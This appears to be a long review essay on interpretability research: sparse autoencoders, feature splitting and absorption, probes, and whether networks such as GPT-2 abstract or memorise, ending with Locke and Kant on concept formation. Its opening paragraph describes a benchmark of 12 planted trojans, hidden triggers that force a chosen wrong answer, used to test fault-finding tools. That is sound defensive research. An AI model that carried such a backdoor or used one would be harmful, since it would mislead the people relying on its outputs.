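Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that interpretability tools have found comparatively few faults that nobody knew about. They argue that this is partly because many tools only analyse how a network responds to a given dataset, so they miss faults that the dataset doesn't trigger. They planted 12 trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen wrong answer when a certain trigger appears, and proposed finding them as a standard test. The test was difficult for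 16 leading saliency tools. They also tested seven methods that generate new images to strongly activate the network, which can in principle produce a trigger that no existing photograph contains.

Planted faults can still help in choosing between tools. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) tested a way of ranking explanation methods on a network with a known misleading association, and the ranking pointed to a method that did help expose the fault. But a tool that exposes a planted background may not detect an odd style of padding. Probes and TCAV are more limited still, because someone has to name the feature before testing, and the people who used the horse photographs for years had no reason to name the tag. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to remove that requirement.

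## Can a network's concepts be found without naming them first?

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for could examine a network's units one at a time and record what each responds to. This works badly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog".

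One unit can carry both features. Suppose its value is +1 when a text mentions a dog, −1 when the text is in French, and 0 otherwise. A later layer can recover the dog feature by replacing negative values with zero, and the French feature by flipping the sign and then doing the same. This fails only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two values cancel. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, that happens in one text in 10,000. Shi and colleagues point out that the recovery becomes almost perfect as the features get rarer, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

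Units can also respond to several things without crowding. In the two-number cat and dog network, y − x separated cats from dogs, and x + y separated indoor photographs from outdoor ones. These two directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, but x and y each depend on both distinctions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent and has its own direction, d. For a representation x, the encoder gives latent i an activation

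f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

where the weights w_i and the constant b_i belong to that latent. The decoder then multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results, plus a constant vector, to get a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × the sum of all f_i

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises active latents, with λ setting the strength of the second penalty. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

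The penalty also makes activations too small. For example, if one latent could reconstruct x perfectly with an activation of 1, the loss for an activation of f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k highest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a typical training recipe in *C²R*. They ran Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, on 500 million tokens of web text and took its representations at layer 12. Their dictionaries had 65,536 latents, about 28 times the number of dimensions, with separate dictionaries allowing between 60 and 120 active latents. For each batch of 2,048 representations, training computes the activations, the reconstruction and the loss, then adjusts the autoencoder's weights. The language model does not change, and nobody supplies a list of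 concepts.

### From a latent to a label

The result is tens of thousands of unnamed directions, too many for people to label by hand. Jin and colleagues used a common automatic method, in which they gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent was active, with the relevant words marked, and asked for a description of at most 30 words. In their example, the marked words included "round", "circular" and "cylindrical", and the description was about words for round or circular shapes. A second model then read only the description and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the latent. One of those passages mentions the eleventh round of a sports season, and the description doesn't make clear whether that use of "round" should count.

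The share of correct predictions is the latent's interpretability score. The dictionary designs that Jin and colleagues compared each averaged between 0.88 and 0.92. Three people who repeated the procedure on 30 latents agreed with the model's predictions 97.3% of the time, though this figure doesn't correct for chance agreement.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which a dictionary whose directions were kept close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard evaluations. A random direction can evidently be active on a set of passages that can be described, so a good description doesn't show that training has found a feature of the network.

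Even if a latent's description is accurate, the network may not use that latent. A researcher can test this by changing the latent and running the rest of the network. Setting f_i to zero removes f_i × d_i from the representation, and raising f_i adds more of the direction d_i. Because the reconstruction is never exact, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, added back the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so that any change in the output came from the latent alone. A good test also checks for side effects. The RAVEL benchmark, which Jin and colleagues used, changes the latents for one attribute of a city, such as its country, and checks that the model's answer about the country changes while its answer about the language does not.

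### Does the latent cover what its label says?

The inputs on which a latent is active form a category. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees to which this category can match a human concept. A latent detects the concept if it is active on all the concept's examples, even if it is also active on other inputs. It separates the concept if it is also inactive on everything else in the data. It approximates the concept if the match also holds, within some margin of error, across the surrounding space, including regions with no data yet.

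The boundary of a latent is the flat surface where w_i · x + b_i = 0, so one latent can separate a concept only if a flat surface can put all the examples on one side and everything else on the other. If the representations of birds formed a ring with the fish in the middle, no latent could be active on all of the birds and none of the fish. Requiring several latents to be active at once wouldn't help, because latents that were all active on the whole ring would also all be active at its centre. In a dictionary that keeps only the k highest activations, the boundary also depends on the other latents, since a latent with a positive score is set to zero if k others score higher.

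Chanin and colleagues tested coverage on a property with no disputed cases, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. For each letter they trained a probe and found the latent whose encoder weights pointed most nearly in the same direction. One latent looked like a clear case of "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that are on S-words, with recall, the share of S-words that activate it:

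F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.71 would give an F1 score of 0.81. No dictionary's latents matched the probes. Dictionaries that allowed few active latents tended to produce latents with high precision and low recall, and those that allowed many tended to produce latents with low precision and high recall.

### Splitting

Part of the shortfall comes from splitting, in which one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. A latent for mathematics, for example, may become separate latents for algebra and geometry. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with two latents for the letter L, one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L". To detect splits, they give a probe one latent, then two, then three, and count a split when the added latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

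Splitting does little harm when the pieces are easy to find and add up to the whole. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and that size determines how fine the categories are. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that a larger dictionary may learn narrower concepts composed of others, instead of just adding concepts that the smaller one had no room for. Chanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the directions of the first, broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

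*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes how a sparse autoencoder can have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and so have none for punctuation in general. Evidence on hierarchy in language models suggests that the network may still use the general category. So an auditor who finds no latent for a category can't conclude that the network lacks that category.

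### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some examples. The "starts with S" latent that Chanin and colleagues examined was active on most S-words but not on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead, and it carried the first-letter information. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero did. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

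A two-feature example shows why the sparsity penalty favors absorption. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) the direction for everything else about the word "short". Then "sun" is (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). A dictionary that keeps the features separate has one latent for each direction. An absorbing dictionary keeps (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71), which is the direction of "short", so that latent alone can represent the word.

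| Dictionary | Activations on "sun" | Activations on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing: (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the absorbing one has a lower penalty. If 25% of words start with S and 5% are "short", the average penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 for the separate dictionary and 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 for the absorbing one. A limit on the number of active latents also favours absorption, because "short" activates two latents in the separate dictionary and one in the absorbing dictionary. The encoder can easily keep the first latent inactive on "short". If the latent's activation is max(0, x − y), it is 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short", so the latent detects words that start with S, except "short".

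Absorption helps the autoencoder only because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If the second feature sometimes appeared alone, at (0, 1), the absorbing dictionary could not reconstruct it. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, at the rates used above, the broader latent developed the predicted gap. Such pairs are common among categories in language. For example, every robin is a bird.

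To measure absorption in a real dictionary, Chanin and colleagues first find the latents that together best track a letter. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are inactive. For each such word, they find the latent whose removal most damages the model's spelling answer. The word counts as absorbed if this latent's effect is well ahead of the next one's and its direction has some overlap with the probe's. The absorption rate is

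number of absorbed words / number of words the probe gets right

This probably understates absorption, since it misses words that several latents absorb jointly and words on which the main latent is only weakly active. Every dictionary they tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser ones. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, a standard dictionary had an average absorption rate of 0.19, or roughly one in five of the words that the probe could classify.

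The test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later position in the text. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, avoids this problem by measuring how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction instead of removing the latent (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*). This method works in every layer but doesn't check whether the latent affects the output.

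### Do two dictionaries agree?

If a dictionary lists the network's own concepts, a second training run from a different random start should produce the same list. Often it doesn't. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, studied why, using artificial data whose true features they knew. Each example was a sum of about 60 features in 768 dimensions. After training, they paired each learned direction with a true one and averaged the cosines. These are the results when all features were equally common:

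| True features | Penalty on activations | Fixed number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

A value of 0.18 means training found almost nothing, since the closest of 12,288 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14 with any given feature. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so it is unclear which row applies to it.

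Across these artificial settings, dictionaries that agreed more between runs also recovered the true directions better (a correlation of 0.90), so agreement between runs is a useful check when the true directions are unknown. But two runs can make the same mistake. Both could leave "short" out of their S-latents, because absorption comes from the loss and not from the random start.

Choi and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the encoder, which has to estimate all the activations in a single step. Their alternative, ConSDL, instead solves a small optimisation problem for each input. It recovered the artificial features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including the largest. On real vision and language models, its directions agreed 17.6% better between runs than the average of six other methods, and its activations 35.9% better. Absorption could not appear in the test with artificial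 features, because those features occurred independently of one another.

Martin-Linares and Ling tried to extract a stable core from dictionaries with about 65,000 latents. They trained a dictionary, kept the latents that contributed most to predicting the next word, and restarted training with the encoder weights of those latents copied in and frozen. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. This number is a poor guide to how many latents independent runs would share, because copying the weights makes a latent more likely to be selected again, and only latents from the broadest part of the dictionary were eligible.

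### Comparison with simple probes

An auditor who can name a concept and collect labelled examples of it can use a probe, which is simpler than a sparse autoencoder and did better in several 2025 comparisons. *AxBench* (2025) tested whether methods gave higher scores to passages containing a concept than to passages without it. The best methods included a probe and a method that takes the average representation of passages with the concept and subtracts the average of those without. Five methods that learned from labelled examples did significantly better than plain sparse autoencoders, and all five took much less compute to train.

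In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested latents in conditions that might favour them, where concepts are hard to detect. Latents occasionally beat the simple methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of those methods gave no consistent gain. According to Martin-Linares and Ling's 2026 summary of SAEBench, probes that read the representation directly often match or beat latents when labels are available.

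*Position* (2025) accepts these results. It explains that a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct representations but does so imperfectly, so its latents contain less information about any concept than the original representations do. It argues that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to find concepts nobody had thought of, which is their strength, rather than to detect known ones.

This is a good reply, since a latent that was active on a fifth of the horse photographs might have led someone to the photographer's tag. But it needs evidence that dictionaries find such things better than simpler methods do. Kantamneni and colleagues tried latents on misleading correlations and on flaws in datasets. The latents looked promising at first, but the researchers then got similar results without them. The program that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to group heatmaps also found the tag without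 anyone naming it first.

### Repairs tried in 2026

Jin and colleagues blame splitting and absorption on a penalty that treats each input separately. Their method, C²R, adds a penalty on how a latent's activations are spread over a whole batch. For a pair of latents, it squares each latent's activations, adds them up over the batch, takes the square root, and sums the two results. For 25 S-words, five of which are "short", this gives √25 + √5 = 7.24 in the separate dictionary and √20 + √10 = 7.63 in the absorbing one. The ordinary penalty is 30 for the separate dictionary and 27.1 for the absorbing one, so it favors the absorbing dictionary, while the new term favors the separate one. The method also multiplies the new term by the squared cosine between the two latents' directions, so that it has little effect on unrelated latents.

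The reversal depends on the broad feature often occurring without the narrow one. With six S-words, five of them "short", the sum is 4.69 without absorption and 4.16 with it, so absorption again gives the lower sum. Jin and colleagues derived a condition for their guarantee and found that it held in 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs.

The table gives their averages over five training runs. The fidelity score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions when it replaces the original representation, and 1 is perfect. The overlap column is the average cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour.

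| Dictionary | Absorption rate | Overlap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Batch TopK) | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |

OrtSAE penalises latents for pointing in similar directions. Matryoshka, a 2025 design, requires the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group, and so on, which keeps broad latents in use. It has the lowest absorption in this table. Jin and colleagues set it aside because it reconstructs less faithfully, but the difference here is 0.003. An auditor who cares mainly about gaps would probably still choose Matryoshka.

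*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each latent may have a parent, and it can be active only if its parent is. If "starts with S" is the parent of "short", the absorbing solution above is impossible, because the "short" latent can't be active while its parent is inactive. Parents are assigned during training, though, so "short" may get a different one.

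The paper also shows that an apparent hierarchy can easily be spurious. A common test counts one latent as the parent of another if it is active almost whenever the other is. This test made a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the first was faintly active on political words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to point towards the child's concept. On GPT-2 small, an old and small language model, their dictionary did about as well as Matryoshka on splitting and absorption, reconstructed better, and contained many more parent–child pairs that passed both tests. It also had many latents that were never active.

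### What an auditor may infer from a label

A latent's label summarises passages on which the latent was active, so it is most useful as evidence of what an activation means. An auditor can check the label of, say, an "insult" latent by reading a random sample of the passages that activate it, with the same confidence limits as in an outside audit.

An inactive latent supports a much weaker conclusion. As with missed cancers, estimating the share of insults the latent misses requires a separate sample of insults, collected without using the latent. Even that sample may mislead, because absorption concentrates the misses in particular words. If one common slur has its own latent, the "insult" latent may miss every message containing the slur, and a sample from a source where people rarely use it would not show this.

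Neither check shows that the network uses the latent. To test that, the auditor has to set the latent to zero and compare the effect with that of zeroing another latent of similar strength. To find out whether the network treats insults as a kind at all, the auditor should also look for the latent in a second dictionary trained with a different random start and a different size. Once a latent has suggested a property worth auditing, the auditor can collect labelled examples and rely mainly on a probe trained on them. In the first-letter tests, a probe found S-words more reliably than any latent did.

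## Does a network abstract, or does it compare with stored examples?

A probe or a latent can show that a network represents a category, but not what the network retained from its training examples. It may have stored what the category's members share, or stored the members themselves and compared each new input with them. In a fully collapsed classifier with equal numbers of examples per category, the two methods classify inputs the same way, so distinguishing them requires cases that they would classify differently.

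Researchers usually tell the two apart by looking at new cases, rare cases and the order of learning. A learner that abstracts classifies a new cat by the features cats share, so a chance resemblance to one particular dog does not affect its answer, as it would for a learner that compares the cat with stored examples. The abstracting learner will tend to misclassify a hairless cat, which the comparing learner recognises easily if it has stored another hairless cat. The abstracting learner should also learn what cats have in common before it learns the quirks of any single cat, while the comparing learner should start with the quirks and form the category as examples accumulate.

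Researchers who study how children learn language disagree about the same order. Some point to errors such as "you can't happy me", in which a child applies a general pattern to a word that doesn't follow it. Others note that young children often use a verb only with nouns they have heard it with.

### Verb classes in GPT-2

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested the order in a language model whose whole training run is open to inspection. They used 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, from a run of 400,000 training steps, and followed four classes of verb:

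| Class | Examples | Verbs | Sentences | What follows the preposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *to*-dative | give, sell | 35 | 1,841 | *to* a recipient |
| Motion | go, walk | 36 | 1,942 | *to* a place |
| Reciprocal | speak, meet | 16 | 465 | *with* another party |
| Spray–load | spray, load | 16 | 404 | *with* a substance |

At each checkpoint, the model read real sentences up to the word "the" after the preposition, as in "Toby accordingly goes to the", and predicted the next word. Jian and Manning averaged the predictions over each verb's sentences to get one list of probabilities per verb. They compared only classes that share a preposition, so any difference had to come from the verbs.

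They measured difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two lists of probabilities from their midpoint. The divergence is 0 for identical lists and ln 2, about 0.69, for lists with no overlap. Item learning appears as a rise in the average divergence between verbs of the same class. To detect class learning, a ranking test checks whether a verb's divergences from verbs in the other class are reliably larger than its divergences from verbs in its own class.

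For the *to*-dative and motion verbs, class differences appeared 50 steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For the reciprocal and spray–load verbs, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Verbs did not diverge individually before forming classes in either pair. The divergence between classes peaked at about step 3,000 for the first pair and step 1,000 for the second, while verbs within a class kept diverging until the end of training.

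For comparison, Jian and Manning built a learner that only counts. For each verb, it counts the words that occur with that verb in the relevant construction, adds 0.5 to every count and turns the counts into probabilities. As the learner processed more text, the *to*-dative verbs first moved apart because of chance differences in the sentences they appeared in, then came back together. Only then was the distance between the two classes greater than the distances between verbs within each class.

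A second experiment covered relative clauses and whether a verb takes an object ("astounded" does and "fallen" doesn't). Differences between classes again appeared as soon as any differences did. In all three training runs, the object pattern emerged before step 100, the verb classes after step 100 and relative clauses after step 1,000. But the model didn't learn relative clauses for all verbs at once. The median onset was step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for *to*-dative verbs. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 learns by abstraction first, though they acknowledge that the order could also reflect how common each pattern is in the text.

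### Memorisers that pass the same test

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied that learners with no abstraction can show the same order. They simulated learners that estimate each verb's next words only from that verb's own sentences, so nothing learned about "sell" can affect "give". In one noiseless learner, the estimate for each verb moves smoothly from equal probabilities for all words to the verb's true probabilities. In 5,400 runs with invented verb classes, class differences came first in 85%, item differences came first in 12%, and the tests missed at least one of the two onsets in 3%.

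This happens because the class test is a ranking, while the item test requires the divergence to reach a fixed threshold of 0.01. Suppose, for example, that "give" is followed by "family" 50% of the time, "public" 30%, and "airport" and "scene" 10% each. "Sell" has the same probabilities with "family" and "public" swapped. "Go" is followed by "airport" 50% of the time, "scene" 30%, and "family" and "public" 10% each. A noiseless learner starts at 25% for every word. When it is a tenth of the way to the true probabilities, it gives "family" after "give" a probability of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.275.

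| Progress towards the truth | Divergence of give from sell | Divergence of give from go |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0004 | 0.0020 |
| 30% | 0.0031 | 0.0175 |
| 60% | 0.0106 | 0.0697 |
| 100% | 0.0253 | 0.1979 |

At every point, the learner has covered the same share of the distance for every verb and every word, so it hasn't learned classes before items in any meaningful sense. With enough verbs, the ranking test still succeeds almost immediately, because "give" is closer to "sell" than to "go" in every row. The divergence between "give" and "sell" doesn't reach 0.01 until the learner has covered about 58% of the distance.

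Noise can reverse the order in which item and class differences appear. The other simulated learner counts words, as Jian and Manning's did, and adds a constant k to each count. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and two verbs have each occurred once, followed by different words. The divergence between the verbs is 0.0002 if k is 1, but 0.059 if k is 0.01, which is enough for the item test to succeed. In the simulations, item differences came first in about 99% of runs when k was 0.01, and class differences came first in 70% when k was 1. At k = 0.5, the two orders were about equally common.

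This reply defeats the argument from the 50-step lead. One could object that in their first experiment Jian and Manning looked for any rise in the item measure, and applied a margin of 0.01 only in the second. But a rise has to be big enough to notice, and in the table the class difference is five to eight times the item difference. The counting baseline doesn't rescue the argument either, because it used a single value of k, 0.5, and can't represent every possible memoriser. (The real vocabulary is much larger than the simulated one, so the two values of k aren't directly comparable.)

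Some of the original finding still holds. GPT-2 didn't behave like a learner that a few chance sentences can sway, and it separated the verb classes as early as it separated anything. Houghton and Kapatsinski used invented probabilities and only two classes, so they showed that a memoriser could produce GPT-2's pattern, but not that GPT-2 is a memoriser.

### Borrowing from similar cases

A better test would ask whether a model uses what it has learned about one item when it predicts another, since these memorisers can't do so. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, ran a test of this kind. Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating something from few observations by leaning on similar cases. In simplified form,

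estimate = w × the item's own record + (1 − w) × the group's average, with w = n / (n + r)

where n is the number of observations of the item and r is larger when members of the group behave alike. Suppose r is 5, the group's average is 0.3, and an item's own record is 1.0. After one observation, w is 1/6 and the estimate is 0.42. After 50, w is 0.91 and the estimate is 0.94.

Kapatsinski trained GPT-2 on an artificial language of three-word strings. The first word was one of 110 new tokens, the second was X or Y, and the third was A or B. Each first word always appeared with the same second word, and both affected the probability of A. After one pass through the data, the model had learned the effect of X and Y but treated all strings with the same second word alike. By the 20th pass, it distinguished them by first word. When a first word was rare, the model relied more on the average for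 its group (the first words that shared its second word), as the formula requires. Its predictions were closest to the true probabilities after 11 passes. At that point, it gave the group's average a weight of 2.88 and the first word's own record a weight of 1.41, close to the 2.68 and 1.34 in a standard statistical model that pools. With further training, it relied too much on the records of individual first words.

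A transformer can therefore share information between items, which rules out the isolated memorisers as an account of GPT-2 in this task. GPT-2 could still be comparing items with stored examples, because predictions for a rare item also depend on its neighbours under the exemplar rule. Houghton and Kapatsinski warn against taking pooling as evidence of abstraction.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes another move from general to particular, in networks that read a sequence of states from a random process and predict the next one. A network can generalise by estimating the process's probabilities from the sequence it is reading, or memorise by working out which of its K training processes produced the sequence and using that process's probabilities. For intermediate values of K, networks first generalised and then switched to memorising.

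### Why networks memorise rare examples

In a 2020 study that remains the starting point for work on rare cases, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for evidence that networks need to memorise. Their measure for a single training example is

memorisation = chance of getting it right when trained on it − chance of getting it right when trained without it

If networks label an ordinary cat correctly 99% of the time when it was in their training data and 98% when it wasn't, its score is the difference, 0.01. A hairless cat that they label correctly 95% of the time with it in the training data and 20% without it scores 0.75. Retraining without each example in turn would take too much computation, so Feldman and Zhang estimated a similar quantity by leaving out many examples at a time.

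The explanation they tested is that natural data has a long tail of rare but genuine cases. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of cat, each making up 1 in 10,000 photographs, for a total of 10%. Each kind has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a training set of 10,000 photographs. If one remembered example is enough to recognise the next, a network that memorises can recognise the rare cats in about 6.3% of new photographs. A network that ignored one-off examples would have to guess on the full 10%.

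High scores fall mostly on atypical examples, but *APEX* (2026) cautions against treating those as one group, because some are valid rare cases and others are noise. For example, a beagle mislabelled "tabby" scores high because a network can match that label only by memorising it, but doing so doesn't help it classify other beagles. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that a linear model can combine memorised rare features. Such a model could correctly classify a hairless cat in a plastic cone after seeing one hairless cat and one cat in a cone. In their experiments with neural networks, this ability depended on the network's design.

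A high memorisation score shows that the network's answer on a training example depends on having trained on it, but not that the network compares new inputs with that example. Feldman and Zhang's second measure, influence, comes closer to showing such a comparison because it estimates how much each training example affects the answer on each test example. If removing one hairless cat from training makes the network fail on another, its knowledge of hairless cats depended on a single case. In the exemplar account, people's knowledge of categories also depends on individual cases.

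### Learning from the prompt and from the weights

A language model can learn a category from its training, which changes its weights, or from examples in its prompt, which don't. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, asked whether it generalises the same way from both. Suppose a learner hears that a red circle is a "blick", a red square is a "blick" and a blue square is a "dax", and must then name a blue circle. The simplest rule uses only colour and gives "dax". A learner that compares the blue circle with the examples finds that it shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the blicks. If each difference counts as a distance of 1, the exemplar formula gives "dax" a probability of 0.42. Chan and colleagues treated an even split between the two names as the sign of comparison.

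In one experiment, small transformers learned to classify artificial items with two such features. When the labels stayed fixed throughout training, the networks had to store them in their weights, and they always followed the rule. When the labels changed with every sequence, the networks had to read them from the prompt, and they split their answers evenly. Both conditions used the same kind of network and item, so the difference seems to have come from whether the labels were in the weights or in the prompt.

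Chan and colleagues also tested language models trained on web text, using colour and shape words in the prompt. A model with 70 billion weights tended to follow the rule, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion behaved as if it only compared new items with the examples. The researchers suggest that training on language favours rule-like generalisation, but that only larger models learn it. In support of this, a small transformer began to generalise by rule from examples in its prompt after training on sequences that required it.

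Later studies use richer tests. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the real words with invented ones, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. They either fine-tuned a model, mainly Gemini 1.5 Flash, on short articles about these categories or put the articles in its prompt. They then asked the model for conclusions that the articles supported but did not state. For example, if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony.

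The model drew such conclusions better from the prompt than from fine-tuning. In a separate test with invented celebrities, a model fine-tuned to give the description after the name was right almost 0% of the time when asked for the name from the description, but nearly always right when the same facts were in its prompt. The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only the broader category, such as gruds, described only as mammals. A learner with a good abstraction should do well on these, because it could apply what is true of mammals in general to gruds. Even putting the articles in the prompt improved the model's answers only minimally.

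This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, even though learning in the weights now seems less abstract than learning from the prompt, because the two studies test different abilities. Chan and colleagues tested which features decide a label, and Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model combines separate facts into a new one. A network can learn to ignore shape when it names things and still fail to connect gruds with what it knows about abmes. Lampinen and colleagues partly remedied this failure by having the model draw inferences from the articles in its prompt and adding them to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than the prompted one.

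### Rules and exceptions in people and networks

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, compared the order of learning in people and networks. In the first experiment, 207 people learned to sort eight cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in body pattern, antennae and wings. One of these features predicted the answer for six of the bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions. For each person, the researchers trained a small network on the same 240 trials in the same order.

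Among people who saw the bugs in random order, 47.6% followed only the rule by the third of five blocks, and 25.4% had learned both the rule and the exceptions. In the first block, they got only 44% of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing, because the rule gives the wrong answer for them. The networks also fell below 50% on the exceptions before they recovered. This match is less striking because the researchers had chosen the networks' noise and learning rate to fit people's accuracy.

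Scores below chance on the exceptions suggest a rule, but a learner that compares items with stored examples can produce them too. Three bugs differ from each exception in only one feature, and all three belong to the opposite category. If the learner has stored all eight bugs and each differing feature adds a distance of 0.5, an exception's similarities sum to 1.96 for its own category and 2.19 for the other, so the exemplar formula gives the right answer a probability of 0.47.

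The networks' internal representations are better evidence. After 48 trials, the eight bugs lay almost entirely along the direction that separates good from bad under the rule, and the exceptions lay where the rule would put them. The networks had kept the useful feature and dropped the other two, which is abstraction in the ordinary sense. Later the two exceptions moved apart, and networks whose representations regained more dimensions did better on them (a correlation of 0.70). Learning the exceptions meant recovering information that the network had discarded when it learned the rule. When the exceptions were introduced gradually, 65.3% of people learned both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 44.4% of those who saw a random mixture.

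### When one set of weights holds both

Houghton and Kapatsinski object to the whole debate because they see "abstract" and "stored" as two descriptions of the same weights. The words that follow "give" are distinctive partly because of what "give" shares with "sell", so a network can't learn the verb without learning something about its class. The two trace this view to the network that Rumelhart and McClelland built in 1986 to learn English past tenses, in which the same weights held both the regular pattern and the behavior of particular verbs.

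This is right as a claim about a finished set of predictions. In the earlier example, "family" follows "give" 50% of the time and "sell" 30%. Anyone can rewrite the figure for "give" as a class average of 40% plus 10 points specific to that verb, whatever kind of learner produced it. So the probabilities alone cannot show whether the learner used a class average.

Learners that make the same predictions can respond differently to a change in their training, so the question can still have an answer. If someone retrains a model so that "sell" takes a new kind of noun, its predictions for "give" will stay the same if it memorises each verb separately, but may change if it shares information between verbs. Removing a single training sentence should have almost no effect on a summary of thousands, but it could change the prediction for a rare verb if the model relies on that sentence. These tests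 measure how much a prediction depends on one example and how much on the group, which can differ between common and rare verbs in the same network.

For GPT-2, the most useful version of this test would add an invented verb at several points in training, using a few sentences in one construction, and check whether the model also predicts suitable nouns for it in another. Jian and Manning cite a related experiment with invented words by Misra and Kim, who took the middle position that a network's abstractions are themselves made of stored examples. But Misra and Kim tested only a fully trained model, so their result can't show when in training a model begins to apply what it has learned about one word to others.

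## Does learning resemble forming a concept by comparing examples?

A network has to get from particular cases to something that covers them all, whether it keeps a summary or the examples themselves. Many philosophers and psychologists have held that people do this by comparing examples, keeping what the examples have in common and ignoring what varies. If networks work in a similar way, these theories might help explain them, and the objections to the theories would apply to networks too.

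### Four accounts of comparison

John Locke, in his *Essay* of 1690, held that the mind begins with ideas of particular things and moves slowly towards general ones. Every triangle a person sees has its own size and angles, so the general idea of a triangle can't have any particular ones. Locke described it as "all and none of these at once". Buckner (2018) recounts in *Empiricism without Magic*, a philosophical study of image networks, how George Berkeley mocked this passage. Berkeley and David Hume thought that people reason about triangles in general by considering particular triangles and ignoring the details peculiar to each.

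Immanuel Kant's lectures on logic, published in 1800, divide concept formation into three acts. Someone first compares a spruce, a willow and a linden and notices that their trunks, branches and leaves differ. Next they reflect on what the trees have in common, which is that each has a trunk, branches and leaves. Finally they abstract from the size and shape of these parts and arrive at the concept of a tree.

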